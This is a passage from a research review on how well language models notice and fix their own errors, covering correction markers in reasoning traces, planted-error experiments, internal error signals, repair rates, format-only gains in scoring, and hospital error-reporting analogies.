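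Results from later models show that reasoning doesn't prevent a model from abstaining often. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, though both are reasoning models. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) have the two lowest hallucination rates, both running with high reasoning. But both benchmarks use questions with known answers, so these results don't show whether newer reasoning models have become better at recognising questions that have none.

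## Do visible corrections in a model's reasoning predict a right or a wrong answer?

Many language models write out their working before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words and often contains corrections, such as "Wait, I forgot to carry the 1". A reader could take ten such corrections as careful checking or as a sign that the model is lost. The studies in this section examine how corrections that models make unprompted, without planted errors, relate to whether the final answer is right.

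### Counting corrections

The simplest way to find corrections is to search for marker words. For English, *The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses only "Wait" and "But". This is quick, but it counts sentences that correct nothing, such as "But x is positive, so we take the larger root", and it misses corrections where a model drops a calculation without using either word.

How often a model uses marker words also depends on the style it has learned. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions by imitating the traces of a larger model, Kimi K3. Before training, every trace contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and 1% of the answers were right. Afterwards, only 13% of traces contained one, and 31% of the answers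 were right. The smaller model had learned this style from Kimi K3, whose traces rarely contained these phrases. When asked to consider alternatives, the trained model used the phrases 2.4 times as often but was no more accurate. Two models may therefore differ in how often they use these phrases only because they write differently.

Researchers can have a second model label each step of the reasoning. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with human labels 90% of the time. The number of corrections found still depends heavily on the definition. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) counted only clear changes of approach and found them in about 6% of more than a million traces. With a looser definition, nearly every trace can contain a correction.

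Corrections aren't purely a matter of style, though, since they are more common when the model is unsure. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations as the trace unfolded. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on general-knowledge questions, the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. Those traces contained about 20 corrections or sudden realisations per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. Some corrections therefore appear even when the model seems to have settled on an answer from the start.

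### 6,000 attempts at competition problems

In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times each. It got 73.2% of its attempts right on the 2024 problems and 64.5% on the 2025 ones. The same model then scored how strongly each line of its reasoning reversed earlier work, and no human checked the scores.

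A line counted as a correction if its score reached a threshold. Corrections that began within 500 words of each other formed a cluster. The ranges in the table cover thresholds of 20, 30 and 40, which select corrections that are at least moderate.

| | 2024, right | 2024, wrong | 2025, right | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Traces with at least one correction | 93–96% | Over 99% | 94–96% | Over 99% |
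| Median position of the first correction | Word 2,000 | Word 3,000 | Word 1,700 | Word 2,500 |
| Average number of clusters | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Corrections as a share of lines in the last twentieth | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |

Nearly all traces contain a correction, so the presence of one is almost useless for predicting whether the answer is right. Even a strong correction is weak evidence on its own. On the 2024 problems, only 55% of the lines that scored between 60 and 70 came from traces that ended in a wrong answer. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated corrections are often compatible with success, while late, clustered ones suggest that the reasoning has become unstable.

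Length could explain much of this pattern. On the 2024 problems, wrong traces were about 2.6 times as long as right ones and had about 2.5 times as many clusters, so both had roughly one cluster per 3,000 words. The difference in timing reverses when measured as a share of length, because word 2,000 is about a third of the way through a typical right trace, while word 3,000 is a fifth of the way through a typical wrong one.

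The last row of the table is better evidence because it gives a share of lines, which doesn't automatically rise with length. Near the end, wrong traces still contained corrections about five times as often as right ones.

### Are hard questions to blame?

Hard questions could cause both more corrections and more errors. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem 100 times, gets 90 right, and averages one cluster per trace whether it is right or wrong. It also attempts a hard problem 100 times, gets 10 right, and averages five clusters in both cases. Across the two problems, the right traces average (90 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 100 = 1.4 clusters and the wrong ones average (10 × 1 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 4.6. This gap is as large as the real one on AIME, even though the number of clusters doesn't help predict which attempts at a given problem succeed.

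Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had 100 traces for each problem, but the averages in the table pool all the problems, so they don't rule this out. In 320,000 mathematics traces from a small model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that 14.4% of traces with a change of approach ended in a right answer, compared with 32.7% of those without one. When they compared only traces of the same problem, the gap shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3, so difficulty accounted for more than half of it, but a substantial difference remained.

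The result didn't carry over to cryptic crosswords, where traces with a change of approach were 10.5 points more accurate than traces without one. Among traces for the same clue, the advantage fell to 3.3 points, which could be chance.

Even within one problem, corrections may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told the model to reconsider after each mathematics answer, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt fixed about 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to about 72%.

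### Steps that lead nowhere

Feng and colleagues also compared traces of the same question. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the branches that the model had tried and given up. The main measure was:

abandoned share = steps in abandoned branches / all steps

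In all ten models that one study tested, reasoning traces with a larger abandoned share led to more wrong answers than other traces for the same question, in both mathematics and science. The study compared traces by subtracting each question's average from the abandoned share and from the accuracy, then correlating the differences. Longer traces and more time spent reviewing earlier work usually went with more wrong answers too, but less consistently.

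The measure also helped choose between answers. The researchers generated 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and kept the one with the smallest abandoned share. The answers they kept were about 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than answers picked at random. Claude did not have access to the correct answers when it drew the diagrams.

To test whether abandoned branches do harm, Feng and colleagues took 240 traces that ended in wrong answers and cut each off after an abandoned branch. They had the model continue from there with the branch left in, removed, or replaced by a short summary.

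| Model and branch | Left in | Removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% right | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch that the model had already abandoned raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so recognizing a dead end doesn't fully undo its influence on later reasoning. The experiment used only traces that had gone wrong, so the effect may be smaller in general. It also didn't test the effect of removing an equally long successful passage.

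### Checking an answer that is already there

Many apparent corrections come after the model has found an answer, and most of them don't change it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on five sets of mathematics problems and compared each possible answer in a reasoning trace with the next. More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

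The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps, because it includes rounds that start from a right answer and have nothing to fix. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a first answer, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of the first answers were wrong, and further reflection would have corrected roughly a fifth of them, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones.

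It seems hard to train models to correct their wrong answers more often. The researchers fine-tuned two models on reasoning traces, varying the share in which reflection had fixed an error from none to all. The chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%.

Kang and colleagues also found that models reflected more on the easier problem sets, where they reached a first answer sooner and then kept rechecking it. This complicates the objection about difficulty, since harder questions don't produce more of every kind of "wait". Counting every "wait" combines reversals made while the model is still searching with routine checks of an answer it already has. Many routine checks may be a good sign, and a trace full of them would look steady at the end, as the correct traces on AIME did.

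### When longer reasoning goes with success

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six models 100 programming tasks and asked them to number their reasoning steps. On the 14 hard tasks, a higher number of steps was correlated with success for some models and with failure for others.

| Model | Correlation on hard tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.79 |
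| o3-mini | 0.22 |
| QwQ | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.58 |

Gemini averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.1 when it failed. Difficulty can't easily explain this, because harder tasks should produce more steps and more failures, which would make the correlation negative. But Gemini solved only four of the hard tasks and DeepSeek-R1 only two, so one or two different results could have changed the correlations substantially. On the other 86 tasks, the correlations were close to zero. When Xue and colleagues asked the models to retry failed tasks with more steps, Gemini still solved none of the hard ones, so long reasoning may have accompanied its earlier successes without causing them. The study also counted all steps, not just corrections, so it is only indirect evidence against the AIME results.

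Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a more direct exception. In Feng and colleagues' same-question comparison, its mathematics answers were more often right when it spent a larger share of the trace reviewing earlier work, but still more often wrong when a larger share went to approaches it abandoned. Counting marker words could easily obscure this difference.

### What timing and clustering add

If clusters are more informative than a simple count, they should be better at picking out wrong traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this by discarding the traces each rule flagged and measuring the accuracy of the rest.

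| Rule for discarding traces | 2024 accuracy | 2024 discarded | 2025 accuracy | 2025 discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Clusters of corrections | 77.8% | 47% | 68.0% | 56% |
| Number of corrections | 79.2% | 44% | 69.4% | 53% |
| More than 12,000 words | 80.6% | 30% | 71.7% | 39% |

The simple count did slightly better than clusters, and a word limit did better than both while discarding far fewer traces. Clusters did beat a stricter limit of 8,000 words, which gave accuracies of 71.9% and 54.4%. However, these figures appear to be averages over problems, with a problem counted as a failure if none of its traces survive. For example, a 2,000-word limit gives 10.0% and 6.7%, which match three and two problems out of 30. The 8,000-word limit may therefore have scored badly because it removed every trace for some hard problems.

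If the averages do work this way, they also help answer the objection that corrections only reflect how hard a problem is. Discarding every attempt at the hard problems would lower the score, so the gains in the table must come from distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Corrections would then tell us something beyond difficulty, but trace length tells us at least as much.

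In statistical tests, adding clusters of corrections to a model that already included simpler measures of how much self-correction a trace contained improved its predictions, most clearly after 5,000 words. But the tests pooled many attempts at the same 60 problems, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Clusters helped little early in a trace. A rule based on the first 2,000 words discarded 22% of the 2024 traces but raised accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.5%.

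The evidence that the timing of corrections predicts a right or wrong answer is even weaker. Feng and colleagues found little or no link between how early the first abandoned step came and whether the answer was right. Boppana and colleagues used probes to detect changes in the model's answer, and found that corrections didn't consistently come before or after those changes. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow the changes on general-knowledge questions but not on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS 120B, corrections tended to come before the changes. The position of a "wait" therefore doesn't reliably show when the model's answer changed. Frequent reversals near the end of a trace remain a plausible warning sign, but the AIME study didn't report whether this pattern holds within individual problems.

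Wrong traces also had more clusters in every other combination of model and question set that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested, including graduate-level science questions. The gap on the science questions was much smaller, with Qwen3-8B averaging 1.05 clusters in wrong traces and 0.77 in right ones. All three models in the study were small and open. The abandoned share has broader support, because it predicted errors in both science and mathematics and in large and proprietary models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Those models date from 2025, so anyone using either measure on a current model, or on other work such as coding, should first check it against several graded attempts at the same task.

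## How many of its own errors can a model find?

A model's flags don't show how many errors it missed, so to measure its catch rate, a tester needs outputs they know are wrong. They can grade the model's ordinary answers against a key, or they can plant errors. Planting lets the tester choose each error and its location, but a model may find planted errors easier to catch than its own.

### Planting an error in a model's reasoning

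A language model writes a few characters at a time, and each addition depends on what came before. A tester can therefore stop it midway, change a number in the text, and let it continue as if it had written the changed version itself.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models would correct mistakes planted in their own maths solutions. Each model wrote the opening of a solution, another model introduced a mistake, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the first model finished the solution. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5 and reached $15 an hour. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

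The table shows how often four of the models reached the right final answer on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own half-finished solution | Error in another model's half-finished solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

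DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost completely, while the smallest model rarely did. But QwQ, also a reasoning model, recovered far less often when it had to continue another model's text. Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual self-checking.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model flagged an error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly even when their reasoning contains an injected error. A model may redo the calculation without comment, which helps the user but doesn't flag the error. A study that counts correct answers can therefore give a very different figure from one that counts explicit corrections.

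A good test also includes unchanged text, because a model that flags everything would catch every planted error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does this, although it tests a model that judges other models' work. It uses five versions of each of 720 correct solutions, one unchanged and four with different errors. The unchanged copies give the judge's false alarm rate. Several of the experiments below used only wrong text, so they can't measure false alarms.

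### Planted errors and natural ones

A planted error may be too easy to spot because it clashes with the text around it. If one line has 96 and the next still uses the original 80, a model can notice the mismatch without checking any arithmetic. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* avoids this in one of its versions by replacing the right answer with the same wrong number everywhere. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may have been artificially easy to spot, and they suggest choosing wrong continuations to which the model assigns a high probability.

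A model can usually do the calculation that a planted error disrupts, but its natural errors often come from something it doesn't know or has misunderstood. Tsui's results for two small models show how much this matters. In every row, the error appeared in a user's message, and the figures show how often the model then reached the right answer.

| Source of the error | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
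|---|---|---|
| Planted in GSM8K solutions | 89.5% | 65.2% |
| Real mistakes from AI-written solutions | 57.6% | 18.1% |
| The model's own mistakes | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| The model's own mistakes, without the hardest problem sets | 12.5% | 12.4% |

The problems differ between rows, so differences in difficulty explain some of the fall. The model's own mistakes also include only those it didn't correct while writing. Even so, a catch rate measured on planted errors probably overstates the share of natural errors a model would catch.

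Models could also do well on planted errors by noticing that someone has tampered with their text. This seems to be a small problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that current reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect such changes, and only when warned that there might be some. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

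### The same error in someone else's message

The next table shows the average share of correct final answers when an error is in a model's own reply and when the same error is in a user's message. The averages cover the 14 models in Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench*, none of which had reasoning training. In the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply.

| Test | Own reply | User's message | Own reply plus "Wait" |
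|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K with planted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Real mistakes from AI-written solutions | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and puts its average size at 64.5%. It's easy to misread that figure as the share of errors the models missed. The formula is:

blind spot = 1 − (right answers after an error in its own reply / right answers after the same error in a user's message)

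A blind spot of 64.5% means the models recovered from errors in their own replies about a third as often as from the same errors in a user's message. A model that recovered from 10% of errors in both places would have no blind spot by this measure, even though it would miss the other 90%.

Adding "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%. But these tests contained only wrong answers, so they don't show how many right answers the same change would make wrong. The harm could be serious, as it was when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told a small model to reconsider every answer.

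### Changing only the label

Modern AI systems label each part of a conversation by its source, such as the user, a software tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label alone affects whether a model corrects an error. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a record from the system's memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

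| Model and task | Claim only in its own reasoning | With the most effective outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 90% (memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% (user or memory) |

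The rate of explicit correction rose significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. The exceptions, including gpt-oss-20B, started from high rates and had less room to improve.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because they use whichever label worked best in each case. For Llama's maths problems, presenting the claim as a calculator's output added only 3 points. Chen, Su and colleagues also chose problems that the model had already failed, so the gains would be smaller on a random sample.

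When the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, correction rose by only 7 points, which could be chance, so the attention that repetition draws to a claim probably doesn't explain the gains by itself. They also marked the claim off without naming a source. For Qwen2.5 72B, correction rose from 17% to 33% with plain brackets, to 40% with a neutral tag, and to 70% with the memory label. A little under half of the total gain therefore came from setting the claim apart, and the rest came from the label.

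### Inability or habit?

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the blind spot. Chen, Su and colleagues found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and that relabelling made no significant difference to their final answers. The researchers think models haven't learned to treat a statement in their own reasoning as something they can name and reject. General warnings didn't help. When the researchers told Qwen2.5 72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, explicit correction fell from 17% to 3%.

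Training could easily produce such a habit. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. After further training on 5,306 reasoning examples, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 36.3% of the GSM8K errors planted in its own reply, up from 1.9%. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model probably learned to correct itself rather than learning more maths.

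Tsui also shifted Llama's internal activations towards the pattern that appears when an error is in a user's message. This raised recovery from 1.9% to 26% with the text unchanged, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, show little or no blind spot. Chen, Su and colleagues ran 57 trials with DeepSeek-R1, and it explicitly corrected the false claim in all of them, whatever the label.

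Habit can't explain every missed error. When Tsui showed small models their own natural errors as if a user had made them, the models fixed only about 4% to 11%, depending on the model and the collection. They could have caught those errors but didn't, and the rest may be beyond their knowledge. For these models, habit seems to cause most failures on planted errors, while inability probably causes most failures on natural ones.

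### Signals inside the model

A model that always picks the most probable answer has no basis for rejecting it if probability is its only guide, because every alternative scored lower. To detect an error, it needs another signal that can indicate the answer is wrong. Similarly, someone who can't recall a country's capital may still recognise that the name they came up with is wrong.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. The model correctly answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA. When the researchers showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was right, it flagged 32% of its wrong answers (the catch rate) and 2% of its right ones (the false alarm rate). It flagged about 9% of its answers overall, and about 18% of the unflagged ones were wrong, so it resembles System B.

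The probability of an answer's words didn't help predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48). Gemma's stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe of its internal activations at the line break after the answer was much better (0.96). These activations formed before the model processed the request to check its answer.

The researchers then disrupted the model's representation of the answer, which removed almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the activations at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability, so those activations can drive error detection. Removing only those activations had no effect, probably because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

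The probe's score of 0.96 measures how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is right. The score helps explain where the model's flags come from, but it doesn't show that the model could have caught the other 68% of its errors.

Like Gulati and Wunder's probe in the review-budget experiment, other probes give more direct evidence that models contain unused information about their errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separated right from wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right reasoning and 4.55 for wrong. A classifier given only the written text had an AUROC of 0.59.

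Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied three-digit addition in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Using probes, they could usually recover the correct first digit from the model's activations, even when the model was about to write a wrong one. Probes that predicted whether the model would be right were over 90% accurate on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Errors may be much rarer in ordinary use, and most of such a probe's flags could then be false alarms, like System A's.

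### Detecting, locating and repairing

A model may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the wrong step or produce the right answer. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use their probe's signal to correct the errors it detected. When Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B redo the steps that a probe had flagged, it corrected at most 11% of the wrong steps, though it didn't make any right steps wrong. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 27B changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had rejected, but only about a third of the new answers were right. The line-break activations were only slightly better than chance at predicting which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.61).

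In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four fairly small open models reached the right answer less than 40% of the time, even after the researchers located the error for them.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested error detection and repair separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. In the fifth row, each model first guessed where its error was. The last row subtracts the repairs in the fourth row, assuming that checking didn't make any right answers wrong.

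| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Wrong answers it recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Wrong answers it repaired when asked to check | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Wrong answers it repaired using its guess | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Wrong answers left | 25 | 123 | 105 |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, because solving a problem again can fix an undetected mistake. Li reports detection rates only for wrong answers, so GPT-3.5's high rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject answers whether or not they are correct.

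DeepSeek, the most accurate model, repaired the smallest share of its errors, five of 30. Li explains this by suggesting that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make more slips in calculation. This is plausible, and it would mean that the errors left in a very accurate model are the ones it is least able to fix. But the evidence is thin. With only 30 errors, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other models' rates of about 28%. The models also classified their own errors, and those classifications are doubtful evidence of how deep the errors were.

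Li also concludes that hints about the error's location hurt every model, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without. The hints were the models' own guesses, so the result is weak evidence about accurate ones. All three models are also long out of date. A better test would give current models of different strengths the same errors to repair, with enough errors to measure the difference.

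Even if Li's finding holds, the share of errors repaired is a poor basis for choosing a model. DeepSeek ended with about a fifth as many wrong answers as GPT-3.5.

### Right answers spoiled

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check its own answers to three difficult sets of questions from their benchmark, CorrectBench. With CoVe, a method that uses only the model's own knowledge, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With RARR, which looks up outside evidence, the figures were 47.1% and 4.5%.

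Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and checks them all with CoVe. It fixes 0.408 × 200, or about 82, and spoils 0.075 × 800 = 60, so accuracy rises by only about 2 percentage points. If only 50 answers are wrong, the model fixes about 20 and spoils about 71. At these rates, CoVe spoils more answers than it fixes once the error rate falls below about 15.5%. For RARR, the threshold is about 8.7%. A model that makes fewer errors may also spoil fewer right answers, but it has to do so for checking to remain worthwhile.

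Flags can help by limiting revision to the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for the effect on accuracy. With p, s and a as before, r for the share of flagged wrong answers that revision fixes and d for the share of flagged right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = p·s·r − (1 − p)·a·d

The next table applies this to 1,000 outputs from Systems A and B, using CoVe's rates for r and d and assuming both rates are the same for flagged and unflagged answers.

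| | Revise every output | Revise only flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| System A (2% wrong) | 8 fixed, 74 spoiled | 7 fixed, 7 spoiled |
| System B (20% wrong) | 82 fixed, 60 spoiled | 41 fixed, 1 spoiled |

Both systems do better when they revise only the outputs they flag, but System A makes no net gain because most of its flags are false alarms. It would get better results by passing flagged outputs to a person than by revising them itself.

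### Repairs that change only the format

Some apparent self-correction involves no change of answer. Automatic scoring programs search a model's text for its final answer and mark the response wrong if they can't find one. A model may work out that the answer is 42 but reach its length limit before giving it as the final answer. If the model then does so when asked to review its work, the program records a corrected error.

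To separate these cases from real changes of answer, Chen, Qu and Wang asked models to review every answer. They then split the change in accuracy into cases where the program could read the answers from both before and after the review, and cases where it could read only one. The figures are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Total change | Both answers readable | Only one readable |
|---|---|---|---|
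| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU (exam questions) | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MATH | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Hy3, MMLU | +27.5 | 0 | +27.5 |

Most of the large gains came from unreadable answers becoming readable. The two smallest Qwen models changed readable answers fairly often, but usually for the worse. The wording of the instructions could reverse the result. With instructions that often led to cut-off answers, reviewing lowered Qwen3.5 2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points instead of raising it by 8.

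The last column may include some real corrections, because an answer can change at the same time as it becomes readable. To check, the researchers forced the models to state a readable answer based on the reasoning they had already written. Qwen3.5 9B's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, so format explains most of that gain, but perhaps not all of it.

TriviaQA was an exception, with small but real improvements. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the same dataset rose by 3.7 points after it checked its answers. A second look may help more with recalling facts than with the other tasks. The Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the study doesn't show how well they would correct themselves with it on.

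### What is known about the newest models

Chen, Qu and Wang also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. In all five tests, the net gain from readable answers was zero. But the program couldn't read 22% to 49% of the models' first answers, so this result leaves out many questions, possibly the hardest ones.

*AhaPro* (2026) tested Qwen 3.7 Plus on Chinese picture puzzles and compared the first answer the model favoured in its reasoning with its final one. The model corrected 20 of its 203 wrong first answers (10%) and changed four right ones to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, which implies that about 93 first answers were right and that the model spoiled about 4% of them. As with CoVe, the same rates would lower accuracy on questions that the model usually gets right.

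None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. One obstacle, according to Tsui, is that most closed models don't let users control the start of a reply, which is necessary for planting an error in the middle of it. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, did allow this. It correctly answered 99.7% of very simple questions when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Newer models may well do better, since training in reasoning greatly reduces this gap. Their developers can run the same test, and could report the results for planted and natural errors separately.

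## What happens to flags when they are rewarded or punished?

Someone who notices an error may not report it if doing so would hurt them. The share of errors that get reported can therefore change while the number of errors stays the same. Studies of hospitals showed this long before anyone trained language models to admit mistakes.

### Nurses who feel free to report

In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, reported that hospital units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected drug errors, the opposite of what she had expected. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her paper, which covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and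 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates (a correlation of 0.74), and the pattern remained after Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were.

One explanation is that staff in the well-led units were more willing to admit errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

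The best evidence comes from comparing errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which could be chance, for errors they also found in the charts. If well-led units had made more errors, the investigators should have found more in their charts too. But with only eight units, both correlations are imprecise.

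Differences in reporting would have to be very large to explain the whole range of recorded error rates. If every unit made 30 errors per 1,000 patient-days, the investigators would have found 79% of them in one unit and 8% in another. Edmondson acknowledges that she couldn't separate how many errors staff made from how many the investigators detected, so her study doesn't show that the open units were safer. Still, a manager who ranked the units by recorded errors could easily have punished the wrong ones.

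### Hospitals that look harder

A count can also rise because people search more thoroughly. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, studied a measure that rated American hospitals by how many surgical patients developed blood clots in their veins. According to HealthDay, they used data on 2,838 hospitals and calculated scanning and clot rates from 954,926 surgical discharges. Hospitals with better quality scores gave more patients preventive treatment but had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for patients' risk.

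Scanning could explain this, because a hospital records only the clots it finds. MDedge reported that the hospitals that scanned least diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that scanned most diagnosed 13.5. But hospitals might also scan more because their patients get more clots. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) therefore repeated the analysis with clinical records and a more detailed adjustment for risk. Scanning was still the dominant influence on clot rates, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with them. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that higher clot rates led to the extra scanning.

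Ju and colleagues concluded that public reports and payment schemes should probably not use the measure. A hospital could improve its score by scanning fewer patients, and some clots would then go untreated.

### Cars that hand back control

Companies testing driverless cars in California faced a similar problem. Under rules dating from 2014, they had to report every year how often the self-driving system disengaged, meaning that it failed or that the safety driver took over to keep the car safe. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. Waymo and Cruise both publicly disputed the measure in early 2020, even though they had some of the best figures.

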